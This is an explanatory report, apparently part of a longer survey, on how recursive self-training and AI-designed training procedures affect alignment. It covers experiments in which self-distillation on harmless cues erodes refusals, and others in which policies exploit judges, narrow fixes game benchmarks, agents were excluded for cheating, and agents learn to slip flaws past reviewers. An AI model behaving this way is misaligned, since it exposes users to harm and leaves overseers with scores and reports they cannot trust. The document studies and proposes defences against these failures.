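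The most convincing remedies bring in information that the loop could not have produced, such as true answers, new labels from a trusted source or the result of running a program. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly finds that self-training works where answers can be checked and degrades elsewhere. The evidence on alignment has a large gap. Only two of the failures below come from general instructions, and no test of a remedy measured whether the model still refused dangerous requests, although refusal can change even when the training data are harmless.

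| Failure | Early warning sign | Remedy | Strength of evidence | Checkable answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality falls in round 3 | Falling win rate with a judge from outside the loop | Fresh prompts; original preference pairs mixed in | Weak: nobody tested fresh prompts here, and old pairs did not prevent the fall | No |
| Questions become less varied | Less variety at a fixed length; longer questions | Human examples, 1 to 5% of a large dataset | Moderate: gains of 1.4 to 3.0 points over R-Zero on two models | Yes |
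| Policy overoptimises a reward model | Proxy score rises while a trusted score falls | New labels each round, pooled with the old ones; restart from the original model | Good for small models with simulated labels; some overoptimisation remains | No |
| Policy exploits a judge | Reward rises while accuracy falls; stock phrases | True answers for the judge on 1 to 10% of prompts | Strong effect, but one model and one dataset | Yes |
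| Prompt writer exploits a judge | Unsolvable questions; near-random verdicts | Retrain the judge; add a little verified data | Moderate: delays the plateau in one model | Yes |
| Invalid tasks enter training | Agreement among answers exceeds their accuracy | Strict filter that runs each task | Strong on two artificial tasks | Yes |
| Preference labels are unreliable | Successive models rank the same answers differently | Soften labels according to agreement | Limited: modest gains over two rounds | Yes |

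## Can repeated training on harmless data make a safe model unsafe?

A model can stop refusing harmful requests after repeated training on its own answers, even when those answers start out safe. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) took models that declined a set of dangerous requests and trained them this way. The resulting models complied with nearly every harmful request in a benchmark, although the only outside input was a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent".

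### Learning to answer as if a cue were there

Self-distillation, like the context distillation described earlier, trains a model to answer as it would if it were given some extra text. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the prompt $x$ and the extra text $c$, here called the cue, while the student receives only the prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. In recursive self-distillation, the updated student becomes the next teacher, so the target changes with every update.

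In the off-policy version, the teacher writes an answer $y$ with the cue in view, and training minimises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

$y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $\bar\theta$ denotes the teacher's parameters, which stay fixed during the update because training could otherwise close the gap by making the teacher insensitive to the cue. In the on-policy version, the student generates the answer without the cue, the cue comes after the answer like a user's reaction, and the two distributions swap places in the formula.

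### From refusal to compliance

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had an OpenAI model write 20 harmful prompts on subjects such as weapons, hacking and self-harm. They trained two open models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on one answer at a time. Qwen3 initially refused almost every prompt, while Phi-4 often turned to a safer subject, such as home security when asked about theft. A few of these first answers were borderline, such as one in which Phi-4 declined a request about improvised weapons but then discussed household objects for self-defence.

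The two neutral cues were "Excellent" and "I like Owls". Adding either one to the prompt did not make the untrained models more compliant. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control. The researchers averaged results over three random seeds and used two benchmarks that contain none of the training prompts. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe questions and measures how often a model complies, while StrongREJECT has 313 and scores how harmful the answers are.

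Off-policy training with the "Excellent" cue raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4. The owl cue raised Phi-4's rate to 89 per cent. On-policy training had a smaller effect, with rates of 47 to 57 per cent for "Excellent" and 73 per cent for Qwen3 with the owl cue. The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same, so the effect of repeated self-distillation depends on the cue.

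The models' scores on GSM8K and on a test of following explicit instructions did not fall, so a developer who tracked only ordinary abilities would not have noticed anything wrong.

Compliance increased only with a moving teacher. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the first teacher's 20 answers slightly reduced it, and self-distillation from a frozen teacher did not increase it. With a moving teacher, the data stop being safe once the model starts to comply, because it then writes harmful answers to the harmful prompts and trains on those too. A filter that checked every answer might have stopped the process at that point, but the paper reports no such test.

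The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with messages from two simulated users, an enthusiastic learner and someone who valued practicality, both written by a smaller Qwen3 model. In the on-policy version, the users praised the first refusals for qualities such as being clear and firm, yet Qwen3's compliance rose from 31 per cent to as much as 55 per cent. In the off-policy version, where the user stated a preference for clear or useful explanations before the answer, compliance reached 64 per cent. But the on-policy users had instructions to give only positive feedback, so they also praised unsafe answers once these appeared. The result doesn't show that praise for refusals alone would be enough to cause this rise.

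The effect grew with model size. Off-policy training with "Excellent" made the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, slightly less compliant, but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's scores by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 66 points on SORRY-Bench, so the effect on that test probably levelled off because compliance was close to 100 per cent. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, which gives self-distillation more to amplify.

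All these figures come from checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that the researchers selected for being misaligned. They tested several checkpoints from each run on a smaller set of questions, excluded those with more than 5 per cent broken output, and reported the one with the worst combined safety scores. The figures show how bad a run can get, but they overstate the misalignment a developer should expect after stopping at an arbitrary point. Further training eventually produced nonsense, such as endless repetition of the cue, an extreme form of the loss of quality discussed earlier.

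### Why the first few words may matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes how an answer begins and that recursion amplifies this change. When they compared the trained Qwen3 model with the original, token by token, the two differed mostly in the first few tokens. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects those tokens. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, so a model that stops opening that way may have lost much of its protection.

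Suppose the cue multiplies the odds of an unusual opening by 1.5, and the opening initially has a probability of 1 per cent. A student that fully matches a frozen teacher stops at about 1.5 per cent. If each student becomes the next teacher and the cue has the same effect every time, ten rounds multiply the odds by $1.5^{10}\approx58$, and the probability reaches 37 per cent. A judge's constant bias compounds in the same way in a loop that resets its reference model.

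This would also explain the control cue's effect, since that cue moves probability towards openings that already lead to refusals. It doesn't explain why "Excellent" leads to compliance, since that cue did not make the untrained models more compliant. The researchers present the idea as a hypothesis and have not tested it, for example by holding the first few tokens fixed during training.

### Do the training prompts have to be harmful?

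In preliminary tests, randomly generated benign prompts did not cause the effect. The researchers therefore searched for benign prompts that would. They defined $J(\theta)$ as the average difference in log-probability per token between a compliant answer and a safe one, over a separate set of harmful requests. The compliant answers came from a model that had already become misaligned. If self-distillation on a benign prompt would change the parameters by $\Delta\theta$, the prompt's score is

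$$\nabla J(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta,$$

which estimates how much that update would raise $J$. INFUSER uses a similar calculation to find questions that improve accuracy. The researchers trained on the highest-scoring prompts and repeated the search every 20 updates. They also tried mixtures of harmful and random benign prompts, and a fixed set of the 20 benign prompts with the lowest scores. These are the compliance rates on SORRY-Bench after off-policy training with "Excellent":

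| Training prompts | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random benign | 72% | 90% |
| Benign, highest scores | 83% | 70% |
| Benign, lowest scores | 28% | 55% |

The fourth row is the best evidence that harmless data can make a model unsafe, because the training included no harmful requests for the model to answer. But the damage was less severe than the compliance rates suggest. The same models scored only 24 and 21 per cent on StrongREJECT, up from about 11 and 4, so many of their answers complied but contained little harmful content.

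The last row is harder to explain because Phi-4's compliance doubled on the prompts that the search rated least risky, which doesn't fit well with the preliminary finding that random benign prompts are safe. The researchers calculated the risk scores only once, before training began, and the scores may be unreliable for Phi-4. Alternatively, dangerous prompts may be less rare for Phi-4 than for Qwen3.

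An ordinary developer would choose a cue for some useful purpose and would not search for prompts that damage refusals. The paper leaves open whether self-distillation also damages refusals when developers use it to improve a skill such as programming. It also covers only two model families, with no model larger than 32 billion parameters.

### Practising code and losing refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied self-training that has a useful purpose. They tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after training with Absolute Zero, in which models write their own programming tasks. They used HarmBench, SALAD-Bench and HEx-PHI to measure how often each model responded safely to harmful requests. For the two models specialised in programming only, they also used RedCode-Gen to measure how often each refused to write malicious code.

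| Model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | HEx-PHI | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0 → 59.5% | 75.4 → 69.2% | 59.0 → 56.3% | – |
| 14B base | 64.8 → 57.0% | 78.2 → 70.8% | 70.3 → 58.7% | – |
| 7B coder | 70.5 → 63.5% | 82.1 → 72.7% | 70.0 → 59.3% | 31.3 → 0.6% |
| 14B coder | 66.5 → 60.8% | 73.4 → 67.7% | 55.3 → 45.0% | 32.5 → 5.0% |

Some of these changes are small enough to be partly chance, but safety fell in all 14 comparisons. The models almost stopped refusing requests for malicious code, possibly because the training rewarded them for writing and solving code. Their original safety training was weak, so the results may not apply to a model that refuses more reliably.

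Shao and colleagues examined the 7B coder model's self-generated tasks and solutions and found nothing explicitly harmful. They then fine-tuned the original model on all the correctly solved tasks from the run. Its HarmBench safety rate fell to 52.25 per cent after this supervised training, compared with 63.5 per cent after reinforcement learning.

The researchers conclude that optimisation pressure may be a main cause, but the comparison changed more than the training objective. The supervised data included answers written by later versions of the model, so those answers were off-policy for the original model, whereas reinforcement learning used answers from the current policy. Off-policy training was also usually more harmful than on-policy training in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments.

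The pattern also appeared in SEAgent, which learns to use a computer through practice tasks that get harder as it improves. The share of risky tasks in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent after training. Greater competence could explain part of this rise, since the agent also became much better at ordinary tasks, but it also began carrying out harmful instructions that it had previously refused.

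### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Harmless-looking data can also carry a trait from the model that wrote them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers also came to favour owls. When the teacher was broadly misaligned, the student gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations (Nature Asia's summary of the paper, 2026).

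The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, made the stronger claim that it occurs only when the two share a base model. A self-training loop nearly always meets that condition, because each version of the policy descends from the model that generated its training data. If round two gives the policy a slight tendency to flatter, its answers to unrelated questions could pass that tendency on to the round-three model, and a filter for flattery would find nothing to remove. Restarting from the original model each round would not necessarily help, since the original has the same base, but using a generator from another model family might.

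Subliminal learning differs from progressive misalignment because the teacher must already have the trait. It is unclear how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues tested simple traits, such as favourite animals, and Nature Asia notes that the mechanism remains unknown. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small add-on matrices instead of the whole model. Researchers have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and small Qwen and Gemma models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the GPT results involved LoRA. LoRA cannot explain progressive misalignment, because those experiments trained all the parameters.

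### Adding safety data

The simplest remedy is to include safety examples in every round, but there is little direct evidence on how well this works. Shao and colleagues added them only after self-training, by running DPO on 1,000 safety preference pairs. The 7B base model's HarmBench safety rate had fallen from 64.0 to 59.5 per cent during self-training, and DPO raised it to 62.75 per cent, recovering 13 of the 18 safe responses lost on the 400 test prompts. The closest test of mixing in safety training throughout is Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, in which continued rewards for following a constitution slowed the damage from rewards for harmful answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments with data mixtures show that random benign prompts are a poor substitute for safety data.

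A model can also write its own safety data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, developed a method for reasoning models that have lost some of their refusals:

1. Freeze a copy of the model.
2. Give the copy harmful prompts, with an added instruction that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.
3. Give it harmless prompts without the instruction.
4. Use a separate safety classifier to discard unsafe responses.
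5. Fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, without the instruction.

Qwen3-8B's share of harmful answers fell from 35.1 to 9.1 per cent on HarmBench and from 38.4 to 7.4 per cent on WildJailbreak. Its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent, and its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 76.1 to 78.4. The safety gains may be somewhat overstated, because the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered the training data and graded the answers on both harmfulness tests.

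The instruction to refuse was important. Without it, Qwen3-8B's average unsafe-or-overcautious score rose slightly after training, from 19.6 to 21.3 per cent, whereas the full method reduced it to 4.5 per cent. In the version without the instruction, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter 3 per cent of the time, while one that it handles safely 95 per cent of the time passes 77 per cent of the time. The filter therefore keeps mostly prompts on which the model needs no further training.

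*ThinkSafe* closely resembles off-policy self-distillation, the procedure that did the most damage in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiment. But its cue encourages refusal, its teacher is frozen, and a classifier checks the answers. Lee, Park and colleagues tested it with a single round of fine-tuning on models of up to 8 billion parameters and left repeated rounds to future work. They also assume that the model can still recognise harm. In a long loop, generating the refusals with the original model may therefore be safer than using the latest one, although nobody has tested this.

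### Setting a limit on drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose stopping a loop when its outputs have moved too far from where they began. Their Goal Drift Index combines four differences between the current and original responses:

$$0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}.$$

The first term compares the embeddings of the responses, and the second tracks changes across many responses. The other two compare formatting and word frequencies. The researchers set the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using a small calibration set. The loop also stops if quality levels off or seems likely to drop, or if a response breaks all its stated constraints.

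The method was tested with Qwen3-8B on 189 programming, mathematics and truthfulness tasks. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35, and quality rose by 18.3 per cent on programming, 16.8 per cent on mathematics and 3.8 per cent on truthfulness. The truthfulness tasks still produced 170 constraint violations, more than half of them fabrications, so drift below the threshold did not guarantee honest answers. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent.

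These results provide little evidence about refusals. The loop improved responses by rewriting prompts, and no update to the model's parameters was described. The tests included no harmful requests. No run without the safeguards was included for comparison, so the low drift may not be due to them.

The index measures only the size of a change, so a useful correction can count as much as a new fault. It can also miss large changes. For example, if the new response is unrelated in meaning to the old one, which gives 0.5 on the first term, and the other three terms are all 0.3, the index is 0.376, which is below the threshold. If the loop checks only mathematics answers, it will not detect a change in how the model responds to dangerous requests.

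### Testing the model after each round

Checking examples one at a time cannot show that a dataset is safe, because an example's effect depends on the model and the training procedure as well as the text. The same 20 answers were harmless when the teacher was frozen but started a slide towards compliance when it was moving. Small effects also add up. If each of 1,000 examples raises the log-odds of complying with a dangerous request by 0.005, no single example makes a noticeable difference, but together they multiply the odds by $e^5\approx148$, which raises a compliance rate of 1 per cent to 60 per cent.

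A safety test after every round measures the combined effect, whatever its causes. Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps, tested two models on HarmBench every ten steps, and saw safety decline gradually. They recommend testing each update before deployment and keeping earlier versions as backups. The tests also need to be frequent. The off-policy models in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiment reached their reported levels after only 80 to 120 updates with "Excellent", so a test after several thousand updates could come too late.

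Each result should also be compared with the original model's. On 440 questions, a compliance rate near 31 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a rise of 2 points from one round to the next would look like noise. After ten rounds, the rise from the original model would be 20 points. Adding harmless requests to the test would reveal a model that stays safe only by refusing too much.

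Detecting rare failures requires much larger tests. If a model refuses all 440 questions, its true failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as 0.7 per cent. A developer who keeps choosing whichever version passes will also tend to select versions that suit those particular questions, and training on data that resembles an evaluation has a similar effect. A second set of questions, which the developer doesn't use to choose between versions, gives a fairer estimate.

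## What happens when an AI agent designs the training procedure?

In all the loops described so far, people decided how to produce the prompts, which judge to use and what loss to minimise. An AI agent can now make those decisions. It works in an outer loop where each attempt is a whole training procedure: it chooses the data, labels and method, trains a model, reads the score and tries again.

Self-Rewarding continues training from its latest policy, so one round's mistakes stay in the parameters. In the main study below, every attempt starts from the same untrained model, and only the knowledge of which recipes scored well carries over. So the main danger there is that the search finds a recipe that raises the score without fixing the problem.

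Agents can already run such experiments reliably. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers 1,338 agent runs, which averaged 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations each. The agents improved the base model on all seven benchmarks. However, *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) summarises that study as showing that agents fix technical faults but rarely reconsider their strategy. Agents also struggle to find data. According to *ANDES* (2026), searching and filtering the web often overwhelms an agent's limited context, so *ANDES* gives agents a tool that generates data instead.

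### Ten alignment failures, five agents each

The most detailed test of an outer loop for alignment comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley. They chose ten alignment failures and, for each one, an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that often showed it. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to fix one failure at a time:

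1. Four agents survey the research literature.
2. Five other agents work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, picks an idea and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that train on benchmark data or on text from Claude or any larger model.
4. The agent's program trains the policy for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
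5. A separate evaluator scores the trained policy, and the result goes on the leaderboard.
6. The agents return to step 2 until 48 hours have passed or progress stops.

The ban on text from larger models matters because an agent could otherwise improve the small model just by training it to imitate Claude.

### Why the score combines several benchmarks

Each failure has three to five benchmarks that the agents try to improve. For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the untrained policy and a perfect score the method has closed:

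$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

The overall score is the geometric mean, $(c_1c_2\cdots c_n)^{1/n}$, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

Suppose two benchmarks measure flattery. In the first, users state a wrong fact, and in the second they ask for comments on their own writing. A hidden benchmark, which the agents never see, has users who push back over several turns. Three methods might score as follows:

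| What the policy learns | Facts | Writing | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: to correct wrong facts | 90% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 5% |
| B: to disagree whenever a prompt contains "I think" or "I wrote" | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| C: to keep to its honest view | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 35% |

An ordinary average ranks A above C, although A does not reduce flattering comments on writing. The geometric mean ranks C above A but still puts B first, and only the hidden benchmark shows that B has learned a trick.

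Real searches also find narrow fixes. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others it widened the gap by 11.9 per cent and closed it by only 2.0 per cent. It also closed 69.4 per cent of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so anyone relying on that test alone could have mistaken this narrow fix for a general one. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a different benchmark. The winning methods improved on the benchmarks they were optimised for, but their average scores on the others barely changed.

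The evaluator also rejects methods that damage general ability, using tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. This check misses most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic's announcement says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. A retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), more accurately describes general ability as "largely" preserved.

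### What the agents achieved

| Failure | Gap closed | What the hidden benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen type of jailbreak |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
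| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under European data-protection law |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen text adventures |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback from a user |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained policy on the hidden benchmark. For further tests, the researchers chose whichever leading method had the best hidden score. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

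The hidden benchmark had helped to choose the methods, so the fairest test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents difficult conversations and another judges the responses. The trained policies did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, so it could share blind spots with the Claude agents that had designed the training.

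The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting new searches from the human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

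This comparison strongly favours the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. An idea that improved two benchmarks but slightly worsened a third scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which ideas one compares. On deception, the six human ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap on average. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20 per cent ahead of the best human idea, which implies that the best human idea closed about 68 per cent. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

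### How the winning methods made their data

The winning method for reducing deception trained Gemma-2-2B on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples, built mainly from the model's own answers. The model first answered ordinary questions without pressure. The method then added pressure to those questions, such as offering a tip for a pleasing answer, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway.

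Another part of the data came in matched pairs. One prompt might ask the model to continue a passage that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the other a passage that names Canberra. The target answer to the first corrects the mistake before continuing, while the target answer to the second just continues. Since the prompts differ only in whether the statement is true, the model can't do well by contradicting everything. Other examples taught the model to keep following harmless formatting instructions, and a program checked those answers.

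The best human idea for reducing deception used the same central mechanism, training the model to give its unpressured answers under pressure. It differed mainly in concentrating on prompts where pressure had changed the model's answer.

For sycophancy, the winning method used a form of self-distillation. The agents found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with flattery and pushed the activity away from it, a technique called activation steering. They then used the steered model as a teacher and trained the ordinary model to match it without steering. The method's 26 per cent score combines uneven results on three benchmarks. The method closed 68 per cent of the gap on comments about users' work and 33 per cent on personal advice, so it must have closed only about 8 per cent on the third.

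To find out whether the data or the training method mattered more, the researchers repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions:

| What the agents could use | Best share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Public data, supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, supervised fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, with self-distillation added | 18.7% |
| Any permitted data and method | 26.4% |

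Letting the agents generate data did not help until they could also change the loss. This result comes from one failure in one small model, with one search per row, but it suggests that better prompts and answers are sometimes not enough. Across the ten failures, methods that used more training examples generally did no better than those that used fewer.

Data alone had a much larger effect in a separate experiment on a far stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best dataset had around 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data. Training on this dataset closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

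Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison is limited because the audit covered only ten failures, while production training has to cover far more. Petri had been an independent test for the small models, but it was not one here because Sonnet 5 optimised the audit score directly.

### Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores

Luck also somewhat inflates the agents' results, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 40 per cent of the gap, and random error in each measured score has a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest score would be, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, or about 51 per cent. The best of six equally noisy scores would be only about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also excluded 2.4 per cent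 of attempts for cheating.

The Petri audit avoids this inflation, because it played no part in choosing the winners. The researchers ran it on methods from different positions on two leaderboards. Lower scores are safer:

| | Untrained | Near the bottom | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Luck could explain part of this, but the researchers also suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that small models may have reached their limit, or that gains may continue too slowly to detect. The pattern is not clear evidence of reward overoptimisation, because the winning methods' audit scores were at most slightly worse than those of the mid-ranked methods.

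The researchers also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiments with constitutions showed that this kind of reinforcement learning can weaken alignment training.

### When people can't easily check the score

An agent can only optimise a score that someone has defined. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, which could include deciding whether a set of test results means a new model is safe.

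Suppose reviewers catch 90 of every 100 flawed safety analyses. If a developer trains an agent on the reviewers' approval, the agent gets rewarded for the other ten and learns to produce more like them. The reviewers then catch a smaller share of the flaws, although their skill hasn't changed. A hidden benchmark can't solve this problem if nobody knows the right answers.

Combining evidence from several tests is also difficult. If a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has about a one in 10 million chance of passing them all. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten share a blind spot that hides the danger, the model's chance of passing them all is at least 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlations to be stronger in AI research, because agents often share parameters and training data. Their argument is theoretical and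 applies even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They see two main ways forward: training agents on easier tasks in the hope that their skills carry over, and improving supervision, for example by splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check.

Scores on defined benchmarks also depend on judgement. In the August study, a language model grades some of the benchmarks and all the audits. The study's first version nonetheless contrasts "an objective benchmark" with "a fallible human". The retitled version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" instead.

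When the judge measures only safety, a search can favor a less useful model. In one search on a 32-billion-parameter model, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm at once. The best attempt scored 48.0 on combined safety, but a separate check rejected it because it refused more harmless requests. The best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6. Without the separate check, the search would have selected the less useful model, and the researchers had to foresee this shortcut to prevent it.

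Designing good evaluations therefore takes up more of the work. Anthropic concluded this from an earlier experiment with automated researchers, and identified the main bottleneck as evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* adds that someone must first decide what to evaluate. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, agents have nothing to optimise.

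### How far developers use such agents

*Athanor* (2026), an October paper on outer loops, lets an agent diagnose a base model's weaknesses and write its own data and training programs, while a separate system runs and measures the experiments.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, reported that OpenAI had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could also work on alignment.

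Anthropic calls its Opus 4.8 experiment an early study and says that automated alignment training "could become practical in the near term", which implies that it was not yet standard practice. But AI already contributes heavily to the company's research overall. The evaluation organisation METR examined this contribution in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary of the main estimates in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

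Those estimates mostly concern tasks with clear answers, so they don't show that alignment research is speeding up equally. Chen and colleagues warn that it may fall behind. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each attempt took about half an hour. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and measuring those failures reliably could take many long runs.
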